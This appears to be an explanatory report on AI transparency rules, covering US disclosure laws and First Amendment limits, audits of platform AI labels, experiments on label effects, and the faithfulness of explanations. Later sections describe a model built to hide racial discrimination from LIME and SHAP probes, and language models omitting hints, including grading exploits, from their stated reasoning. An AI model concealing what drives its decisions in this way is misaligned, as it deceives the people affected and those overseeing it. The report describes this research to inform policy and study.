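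As of early December 2026, a federal standard is still only a possibility. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the department can join lawsuits against one, as it tried to do in xAI's case.

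### Laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed another kind of transparency law, which applies to companies that build the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws' common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The laws do not require them to disclose that AI made a picture or to explain why a system refused someone a loan. They are closer to rules on records and access for authorities, and the House draft would make them national.

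### Why the First Amendment treats labels and explanations differently

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception,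 and is not unduly burdensome.

A plain AI label fits this exception fairly well because it states one fact about a product's origin, which the company knows and can put in a few words. In *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld labels stating where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, even though they were meant to inform shoppers rather than correct a deception. In 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed retailers' challenge to a state law that requires a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The retailers argued that the notice was misleading and made a lawful practice sound sinister, but the judge found it factual. That notice discloses AI involvement in almost the same form as the one the loan applicant would get.

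Courts can still reject a label requirement that interferes with the message. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged a California law on election deepfakes. The law required satire to carry a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. The judge found that such a label could fill the entire screen and obscure the joke. He blocked most of the law, then struck it down the following year. A required disclosure can also be too controversial to qualify for the exception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected California's requirement that clinics opposed to abortion provide a notice about state-funded services, including abortion.

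Explanation requirements are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because explanations require more speech, must be written for each case, and may force a company to take a position. Florida passed a law requiring social media platforms to give users a thorough rationale each time they removed a post. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, since platforms remove enormous numbers of posts and each missing explanation could bring a large penalty. Another appeals court upheld a comparable Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the lower courts to examine, for each type of service, whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression.

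In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a third appeals court considered a California law that required platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. California described this as a factual report about company policy. The court disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that the law would make platforms reveal their opinions on contested political questions.

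These rulings are less of a threat to laws that require lenders to explain loan refusals. A platform that removes a post is exercising editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects, whereas a bank that refuses a loan is mainly making a business decision. A reason such as "Your credit use was too high" is a fact about the recipient's own transaction, and lenders have sent such reasons to millions of people for decades. The legal risk is greater when a law requires a company to judge its own system, for example by publishing how it guards against discrimination, as the 2024 Colorado act did. Companies can argue that this forces them to accept the state's view of what discrimination is. Colorado's new law mostly requires companies to disclose facts and gives people less information, which probably makes it safer in court.

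### What the loan applicant gets in Colorado in 2027

If the woman whose bank refused her applied in Colorado after 1 January 2027, the new law would not require the bank's chatbot to disclose that it is AI. The law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes chatbots that only provide information, as long as their terms of use prohibit using them for decisions like the bank's.

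Colorado law requires a bank to tell a credit applicant that it will use a scoring system before the system assesses her. A prominent link on the application page would be enough, so she could easily miss it. If the bank refuses her, federal law requires it to give her the principal reasons or tell her how to ask for them. Colorado also requires it to describe the scoring system's role within 30 days. The bank can cover both in one letter, because Colorado accepts a federal credit notice that also meets the state's requirements.

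The letter might tell her that her account balance was too low and that an automated score led to the refusal. It does not have to tell her that $14,000 would have been enough, or how many points she lost because of her balance. If the bank used a credit report in its decision, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. She can ask for a person to reconsider her application, but the bank may reply that a human review would not be commercially reasonable for a loan of that size.

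The loan applicant is better off in one respect than she would be in the EU under the GDPR alone, because the bank owes her specific reasons even if a loan officer weighed her file independently. If the bank gives her none, she can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. If it gives her the reasons but doesn't mention the scoring system, she can only complain to the attorney general.

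## Whether labels reach people and help them judge

Labelling rules help people only if labels appear where people come across AI content and help them judge what they see. Auditors have checked whether labels appear by searching social media for AI content and by posting AI content themselves. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how labels affect belief and trust, though much of their data dates from 2023 and 2024.

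### What four platforms labelled in August 2026

The AI Act does not require platforms to label their users' posts. But the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public security. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one optional way to do so. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube handle such content.

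The team, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, opened fresh accounts at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 risk-related words connected with elections, security and civic life, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The searches returned 10,722 image and video posts. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 of them from the risk-related searches. They applied the Commission's guidelines on deepfakes from the standpoint of a viewer with little digital experience, and counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was.

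The researchers found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from risk-related searches. The platforms had labelled 14 of those 43, or 33%. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Half of the deepfakes with view counts had at least 160,000 views. The researchers also found fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilations.

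Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers had found through AI-related words. Someone who adds "madewithai" to a caption is probably more willing to declare the content to the platform and less likely to have removed the marks that identify it as AI-generated. Viewers therefore see a label most often when the person posting isn't trying to hide the use of AI.

The true share of risk-related deepfakes that are labelled could be higher or lower than a third, because the researchers will have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the researchers saw no clear signs of AI in them. The audit understates how well platforms do if platforms catch such fakes through hidden marks, but overstates it if the people who make the best fakes also remove the marks.

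A label can also be present but hard to see. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels appeared directly on the post, compared with 82% on YouTube. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest. Labels hidden this way do not meet the commitments signatories make under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Uploads of known origin

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms label AI content by posting their own, so they knew that every upload needed a label. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for hyperrealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 resulting files from empty accounts, sending only the videos to YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of them (61%).

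Fifteen of the 17 files carried hidden marks that free tools could detect, and the other two had only a visible watermark. Although the hidden marks were intact, the platforms labelled only 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files, or 65%. Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files received a label on all four platforms. TikTok labelled neither of the two files made with OpenAI's tools, and X labelled neither of the two from CapCut, a video editor with the same owner as TikTok.

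When the researchers then downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise their own companies' files. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded copy. If someone saves a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore have less evidence that it is AI-generated. California's rules for large platforms should reduce this loss from January 2027.

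When the researchers ran this test, the EU's marking duty did not yet cover systems that were already on the market. More files may have marks if the test is repeated after 2 December 2026. But most already had them in September, so platforms could have labelled many more files without any change by the AI companies.

The gap between 65% in this test and 33% in the search for deepfakes has several possible causes. People who post deepfakes may have edited, re-recorded or copied them, each of which can remove marks, or used tools that add none. Creators' own declarations narrow the gap, because they raise the labelling rate in the search but played no part in the test.

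### Whether coverage is rising

The investigative publication Indicator has run similar tests twice. In October 2025 it reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled 169 (33%) of 516 posts containing AI images and videos. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

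| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

Coverage appears to have risen, but the two tests used different files, and the September percentages come from 8 to 17 uploads per platform. Indicator found that the result depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. According to IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI in March, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Testing more Meta images would therefore have lowered the rates for those three platforms. YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in March but missed an OpenAI video in September, which suggests detection can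 also get worse.

Older searches of public posts had similar results. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and roughly half of those disclosed it, often only through a hashtag in a long caption. The researchers found only 13 AI posts on Instagram, three of which were labelled. Instagram's web version did not show AI labels at the time, but it does now.

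AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) covers 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content automatically. In one month, these accounts published more than 43,000 posts, which drew 4.5 billion views. Fifty-five percent of the AI content had no label, and TikTok applied its own label to less than 1.38%. Nearly all the disclosure came from the people running the accounts, and only a tenth of them labelled consistently.

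By August 2026, creators accounted for only about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but platforms evidently apply far more labels than they did a year earlier. This matters because people who want to deceive viewers will not declare that they used AI. On YouTube, the share of posts with a label jumped among those uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, after the company introduced a new internal detection system in May. Creators can remove the system's labels, unless a label rests on more reliable evidence. Being able to do so would have helped Tang, the Chinese user who had to sue over a wrongly flagged post, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

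### What platforms report themselves

The DSA requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict content. Sekwenz counted 153 million statements tagged "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions, which make a post less visible, and 1.4 million for labels. Labels made up less than 1% of the reported measures.

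Sekwenz warns against concluding from these numbers that platforms mostly hide synthetic media instead of labelling it. The database counts statements, not unique posts, and the tag does not show that a platform removed something because it was synthetic. The figure for labels also includes only those that platforms chose to report under this tag. Facebook and Instagram submitted about 98% of the statements. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, TikTok and YouTube do not seem to use the tag at all. The same team found an AI label on 34% of the Instagram posts they collected, so 1.4 million is very unlikely to be the total number of labels that platforms have applied.

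### How to measure coverage properly

Calculating the share of AI posts that platforms label requires knowing the total number of AI posts, which neither the DSA database nor China's official totals provide. Testers could solve this by repeatedly uploading AI posts themselves and counting how many get labelled. They would need about 400 uploads to measure a platform's labelling rate to within five percentage points, but the September test used 17 or fewer per platform. Testers should also post genuine photographs to learn how often platforms label them wrongly. Such mistakes can be common. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's Covid-19 warning labels, in which 37% of the manually examined videos contained harmless information but carried a warning.

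Test uploads cannot show what happens to deepfakes that other people post. An AI company that logs its output could give an auditor a random sample of it under confidentiality rules. The auditor could look for matching posts on the platforms and count how many of their views came with a visible label. Counting views instead of posts would give more weight to a deepfake that reached millions. Platforms could help by including AI labels in the data they provide to researchers under the DSA. They currently leave the labels out, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts with automated browsers.

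### How labels change belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, run in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest, and another implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The post had either no label or one of several labels below it. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the claim.

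Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A drop of 0.21 would move somebody from the middle of the group that saw no label to about the 42nd place out of 100, counting from the least convinced. The effect depended on the wording:

- "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the October experiment.
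- "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and a fact-checker's "false" label by 0.23.
- A label in the December experiment that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34.

The plain AI label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post. But they rated it much more helpful for understanding how the image was made than a label that only warned of misleading content. A label can therefore satisfy a right to know without doing much to slow the spread of a fake.

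The experiment probably overstates how well labels work, because people saw a single post instead of scrolling through a feed. Even so, some said they had not noticed the label at first. Every image was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. Platforms also put AI labels on accurate content, and the experiment could not measure whether people then believe that content too little.

### True headlines with an AI label

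Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested how AI labels affect ratings of headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, in 2023, each person rated 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, and half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label on false headlines lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines by humans and by ChatGPT.

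A label that lowers the perceived accuracy of true and false headlines equally does not help readers tell them apart. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale. The AI label lowered ratings by about 0.17 points on average, and if it takes that much off both, the difference is still 1.32. The label would help if AI-written headlines were false more often than others, but in the experiment both kinds were false equally often.

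The second experiment, in 2024, tested why. The label had no significant effect when readers learned that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished the style of a journalist's article, or had written only a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, they rated the headline lower, by about as much as readers who received no definition. People evidently assume that a labelled text is wholly automated. The EU's separate "AI generated" and "AI modified" icons could correct some of that misunderstanding, but a plain "AI" icon without further details could not. Altay and Gilardi also mention an earlier American study in which readers lost much less trust in an AI-written article when it listed its sources.

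The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. According to a research summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people correctly take "AI generated" to describe how something was made, but they take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which readers reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited lower costs.

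### Labels and persuasion

Some of the worry about AI content is about arguments, which can change minds without saying anything false. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student-athletes. They told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

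Ninety-two percent of the people who received a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Even at the edge of that range, the AI label would have reduced the message's effect by less than a fifth. Among older people, the AI label reduced persuasion by about three points, but only compared with the human label.

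The design favoured this result to some extent, because the team corrected factual errors by hand, chose topics on which few people had firm views, and described the AI as an expert. A bare "AI-generated" caption on a dishonest message might have a larger effect. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result with a simpler label. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of a text and interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on support for the policy. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports an experiment in which a label made an AI video seem less authentic but did not significantly change trust or willingness to share.

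Labels may have a different effect in conversation. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The discussions reduced their belief in the theories, especially among those who thought they were talking to a human. The chatbot notice that the EU now requires would therefore have made an accurate chatbot less persuasive, and would presumably do the same to an inaccurate one. The evidence is mixed, however, because Gallegos and colleagues cite other conversational experiments in which the label made no significant difference.

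### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning cancels the influence of a deepfake. In two experiments, Americans watched a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat. Some viewers received a specific warning beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others received a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version with noise covering the confession.

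| Share who judged the person guilty because of the deepfake | 2022 (175 people) | 2023 (275 people) | 2024 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| General warning | Not tested | 63% | Not tested |
| Specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Control group, no audible confession | 12% | 10% | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence in 2023, cutting the share from 86% to 47%, compared with 10% in the control group. This is a substantial effect, but roughly half of warned viewers still relied on a fabricated confession. Some of them may not have believed the warning. Yet even among viewers of the 2022 deepfake who agreed that the video was fake, 54% judged the official guilty because of it, as did 50% of the equivalent group in 2024.

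The groups were small, some with fewer than 40 people, and the story was fictional. Participants might have taken the confession as a hint about the plot, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the framing of the task could explain part of the result. A larger study makes chance a less likely explanation. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants a deepfake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. In their first experiment, with 1,250 people, a specific warning clearly reduced judgements of guilt, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen the video did.

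False warnings also do harm. In 2023 Clark and Lewandowsky told some people that a real video of the confession was a deepfake, and the share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In 2024 a false warning lowered the share only from 83% to 79%. The general reminder that deepfakes exist also made viewers less likely to judge the official guilty, even when the video was real, but no more likely to think it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against such general warnings, which make people more doubtful overall.

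These warnings were long, specific and impossible to skip, so the small labels on social media probably do less. If they worked just as well, a label would cut the share of viewers whom a deepfake convinces from about 87% to 50%. If platforms then labeled a third of deepfakes, and each deepfake reached the same number of people, the overall share would fall to (0.67 × 87) + (0.33 × 50), or about 75%.

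### Posts without a label

Labelling only some posts could also make things worse, because people may conclude that the rest are genuine, as the sponsor of California's SB 1000 argued. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on fact-checkers' warnings in which unlabelled items gained credibility, even after the researchers had explained that they labelled only some items. It also describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which the claim that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

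*Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images but made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims next to a labelled image. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines and found no significant change in how people rated them.

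A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect would need to be. Let c be the share of deepfakes with a label, d the fall in belief that a label causes, and s the rise in belief for each deepfake without one. Labels reduce belief overall only if

c × d > (1 − c) × s

When one third of deepfakes are labelled (c = 1/3), there are two unlabelled deepfakes for every labelled one, so a rise for unlabelled deepfakes half as large as the fall for labelled ones would cancel the benefit. With c at 90%, the rise would have to be nine times as large as the fall. In the second experiment by Altay and Gilardi, the label lowered ratings by 0.11 points, and the estimated effect on unlabelled headlines was 0.04 points, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. Half of 0.11 is well inside that range, so the effect could be large enough to cancel the benefit at today's coverage, though nobody has shown that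 it is.

### The cost of owning up

A label can also reduce trust in the person or organisation that applies it. For *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments and found that people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed it, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Milder wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss.

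People who disclose their use of AI lose trust, which gives them a reason to hide it. Requiring disclosure by law does not remove this penalty, because trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so a company that expects an audit or a leak does better to disclose. This makes enforcement more important, because where nobody checks, honest companies lose trust that dishonest ones keep. The penalty may fade as AI becomes more common, as Ober notes, although it also appeared among people who used AI often.

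The disclosures tested in these experiments come closest to the notice that the AI Act will require banks to give loan applicants. Learning that a scoring system assessed her may give an applicant good reason to trust the bank less and look more closely at its decision. The experiments did not test whether lower trust led people to ask better questions.

### What defenders of labels can reply

Several of the disappointing results come from judging labels against the wrong goal. Gallegos and colleagues used accurate messages, and a label should not stop people from accepting accurate arguments. The EU's label is meant only to tell people where content came from, and labels did that well in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. Most people in Altay and Gilardi's sample wanted platforms to label AI content.

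Defenders can add that some uses of marks don't depend on what viewers notice or believe. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read signed metadata without showing a label, sometimes for internal purposes. A platform can use a mark to slow the spread of mass-produced AI videos, an investigator can use one to find out which tool made a deepfake, and a court can treat a valid signature as evidence.

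This reply is strong for marks that survive but weaker for the copies investigators usually have, which come from social media after a platform has stripped most of the marks. The platform received the original file and could keep the record for an authority, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not see whether any platform does. The surviving Google and OpenAI watermarks help only investigators who can use those companies' tools.

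Good evidence supports the defenders' other point, that coverage has risen. The platforms in the September test labelled about twice the share that Indicator found a year earlier, though they were not the same five. Higher coverage would also reduce the risk from unlabelled posts. But the rise is least certain for carefully disguised deepfakes, which are the ones viewers most need to be warned about.

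### How to measure whether labels help

A better experiment would run in real feeds for several months, with users randomly assigned to see labels on none, a third or nearly all of the AI posts. Both the AI posts and the other posts would include true and false claims. The main measure would be how much more people believe true posts than false ones, because lower belief in labelled posts could come from either better judgement or general suspicion. Comparing users who saw a third of the AI posts labelled with those who saw none labelled would show whether partial labelling makes unlabelled fakes more believable.

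The sample would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues needed 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points on their scale. Detecting a difference one third as large takes nine times as many people, so detecting one point would take about 13,500. A platform could easily reach that many, but platforms keep most of their experiments private. Outside researchers could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that adds or hides labels, but volunteers probably pay more attention than most users, and the extension would miss anyone who uses only the phone app.

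## Whether explanations are accurate and usable

Some researchers doubt that anyone can explain a complex system faithfully, and others doubt that people can use even a faithful explanation.

### Where an explanation can be exact

An explanation can be exact when the score comes from a simple points formula. In the earlier scoring example, the three factors accounted for the whole difference of 105 points. Once the bank had chosen whom to compare the applicant with, there was only one correct explanation, and anyone with the formula could check it.

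Matters are less clear when one factor counts only in combination with another. Suppose a second bank starts every applicant at 555 points and requires 500. It deducts 45 points for a low income and 60 points if the applicant has both used more than half of their credit limit and missed a payment. High credit use or a missed payment alone carries no deduction. An applicant with a low income, high credit use and a missed payment scores 450.

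The rule is short and public, yet there is no single answer to how many points she lost because of her credit use. She would have kept all 60 points if she had either used less credit or paid on time. The two factors cannot each account for a loss of 60 points, because she lost only 60 in total.

### How LIME and SHAP estimate weights

Large models contain too many such combinations for anyone to read directly. Developers therefore use methods that feed the model altered cases and infer each factor's weight from the resulting scores, without looking inside the model.

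LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and has the model score them. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, with one weight per factor, and counts the copies closest to her original data more heavily. The formula only has to approximate the model for applicants similar to her.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a comparison applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each swap changes the score. The changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Suppose the score drops 60 points only when both credit use and the missed payment have been swapped in. Whichever goes in second then accounts for the whole drop, so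 each averages 30 points.

LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chooses. Let p be the weighted share of copies that keep a given fact about the applicant, and suppose the software alters each fact independently. The best-fitting formula then attributes 60 × p points to credit use and the same number to the missed payment. Each factor therefore gets 30 points with a wide neighbourhood, where p is 0.5, and 54 points with a narrow one, where p is 0.9.

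| Method | Low income | High credit use | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with someone who has none of the three | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 45 | 54 | 54 |
| Points regained by changing that fact alone | 45 | 60 | 60 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the rows give different main reasons for the refusal. Under SHAP, the main reason is her income. If she therefore finds a better-paid job and applies again, she scores 495 and the bank refuses her again. If she had cut her credit use instead, she would have scored 510 and passed. SHAP's figures add up to 105 because they divide up the lost points. The last row adds up to 165 because it shows what each change would achieve by itself.

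SHAP also takes a lot of computation. Twenty factors form about a million combinations, so for many models the software tries only a sample of them and may give slightly different figures each time it runs.

### The dispute over after-the-fact methods

Such disagreements are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and compared six popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data that included German credit records. The methods often differed on which factors mattered most, and on whether a factor counted for or against a person. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between methods, and many used the one they knew or liked best.

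Bordt, Finck and colleagues drew the legal consequence in the same year, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer debugging her own model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests. The bank chooses the method, the settings and the comparison, so it can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. For example, the second bank might name income if it expected customers to dispute its payment records. The applicant could hardly prove the bank wrong, since each row of the table is correct by its own method.

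A company can also deliberately make these explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that discriminated by race when it scored real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered copy. It could detect many of these copies because they do not look like real people. The explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

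Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) strengthened this criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as what an applicant should change. They recommend defining the exact question, then running the model repeatedly on cases that answer it.

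This suggests that the sceptics are right about weights but not about every kind of explanation. The statement "Your credit use counted for 30 points" depends on a convention, but "You would have passed with credit use below 50%" is true or false however complicated the model is. Anyone who can run the stored version of the system can check the second statement with one run. The bounds that Günther and colleagues propose adding to such advice are just as testable, though they take more runs.

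A true counterfactual may still be incomplete. If the second bank also deducted points for certain postcodes, it could send the same truthful sentence about credit use without mentioning the postcode. The applicant would have usable advice but would not know that she might have a discrimination claim.

### Reasons that language models write

An employer can now ask a language model to read an application and give the reason for rejecting it. The model generates that reason in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the rejection, even though it is fluent and comes from the system that produced the result.

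In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

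*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists the six kinds of hint given to the models: somebody's opinion, an earlier answer, a visual pattern, a detail in the question's metadata, a way to exploit the grading, and information the model should not have had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

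Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 newer models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one.

| What Young measured | Share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
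| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency, all models | 35.5% |
| Hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, all models | 53.9% |

The best newer models therefore disclose what influenced them much more often than the models of early 2025 did. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That is too little to explain the 50-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's test and its successor in Young's. Training method predicted the result better than model size did.

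The hints about opinions matter most for decisions about people. Suppose a recruiter tells a model that she liked the previous candidate, and the model marks the next one down as a result. If it behaved like the average model in Young's test, it would omit her remark from its explanation nearly half the time, and the rejected candidate might read instead that he lacked experience.

The candidate would probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The figures don't quite establish this, because a model may mention a hint without treating it as the cause of its answer. Either way, an employer that sends the candidate only the final answer and deletes the reasoning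 may be deleting the more accurate account.

Hints planted in exam questions are an artificial test, and models may behave differently without them, but some unfaithfulness remains. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Whether a model mentions an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

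Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide over time, because recent models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Looking inside the model

A more ambitious approach is to ignore what the model writes and examine its internal workings. Interpretability researchers try to break a neural network into parts that a person can understand and trace how those parts combine to produce an output. If they succeeded completely, a company could explain any decision by describing how the network produced it.

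Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey, who works there, announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, but does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

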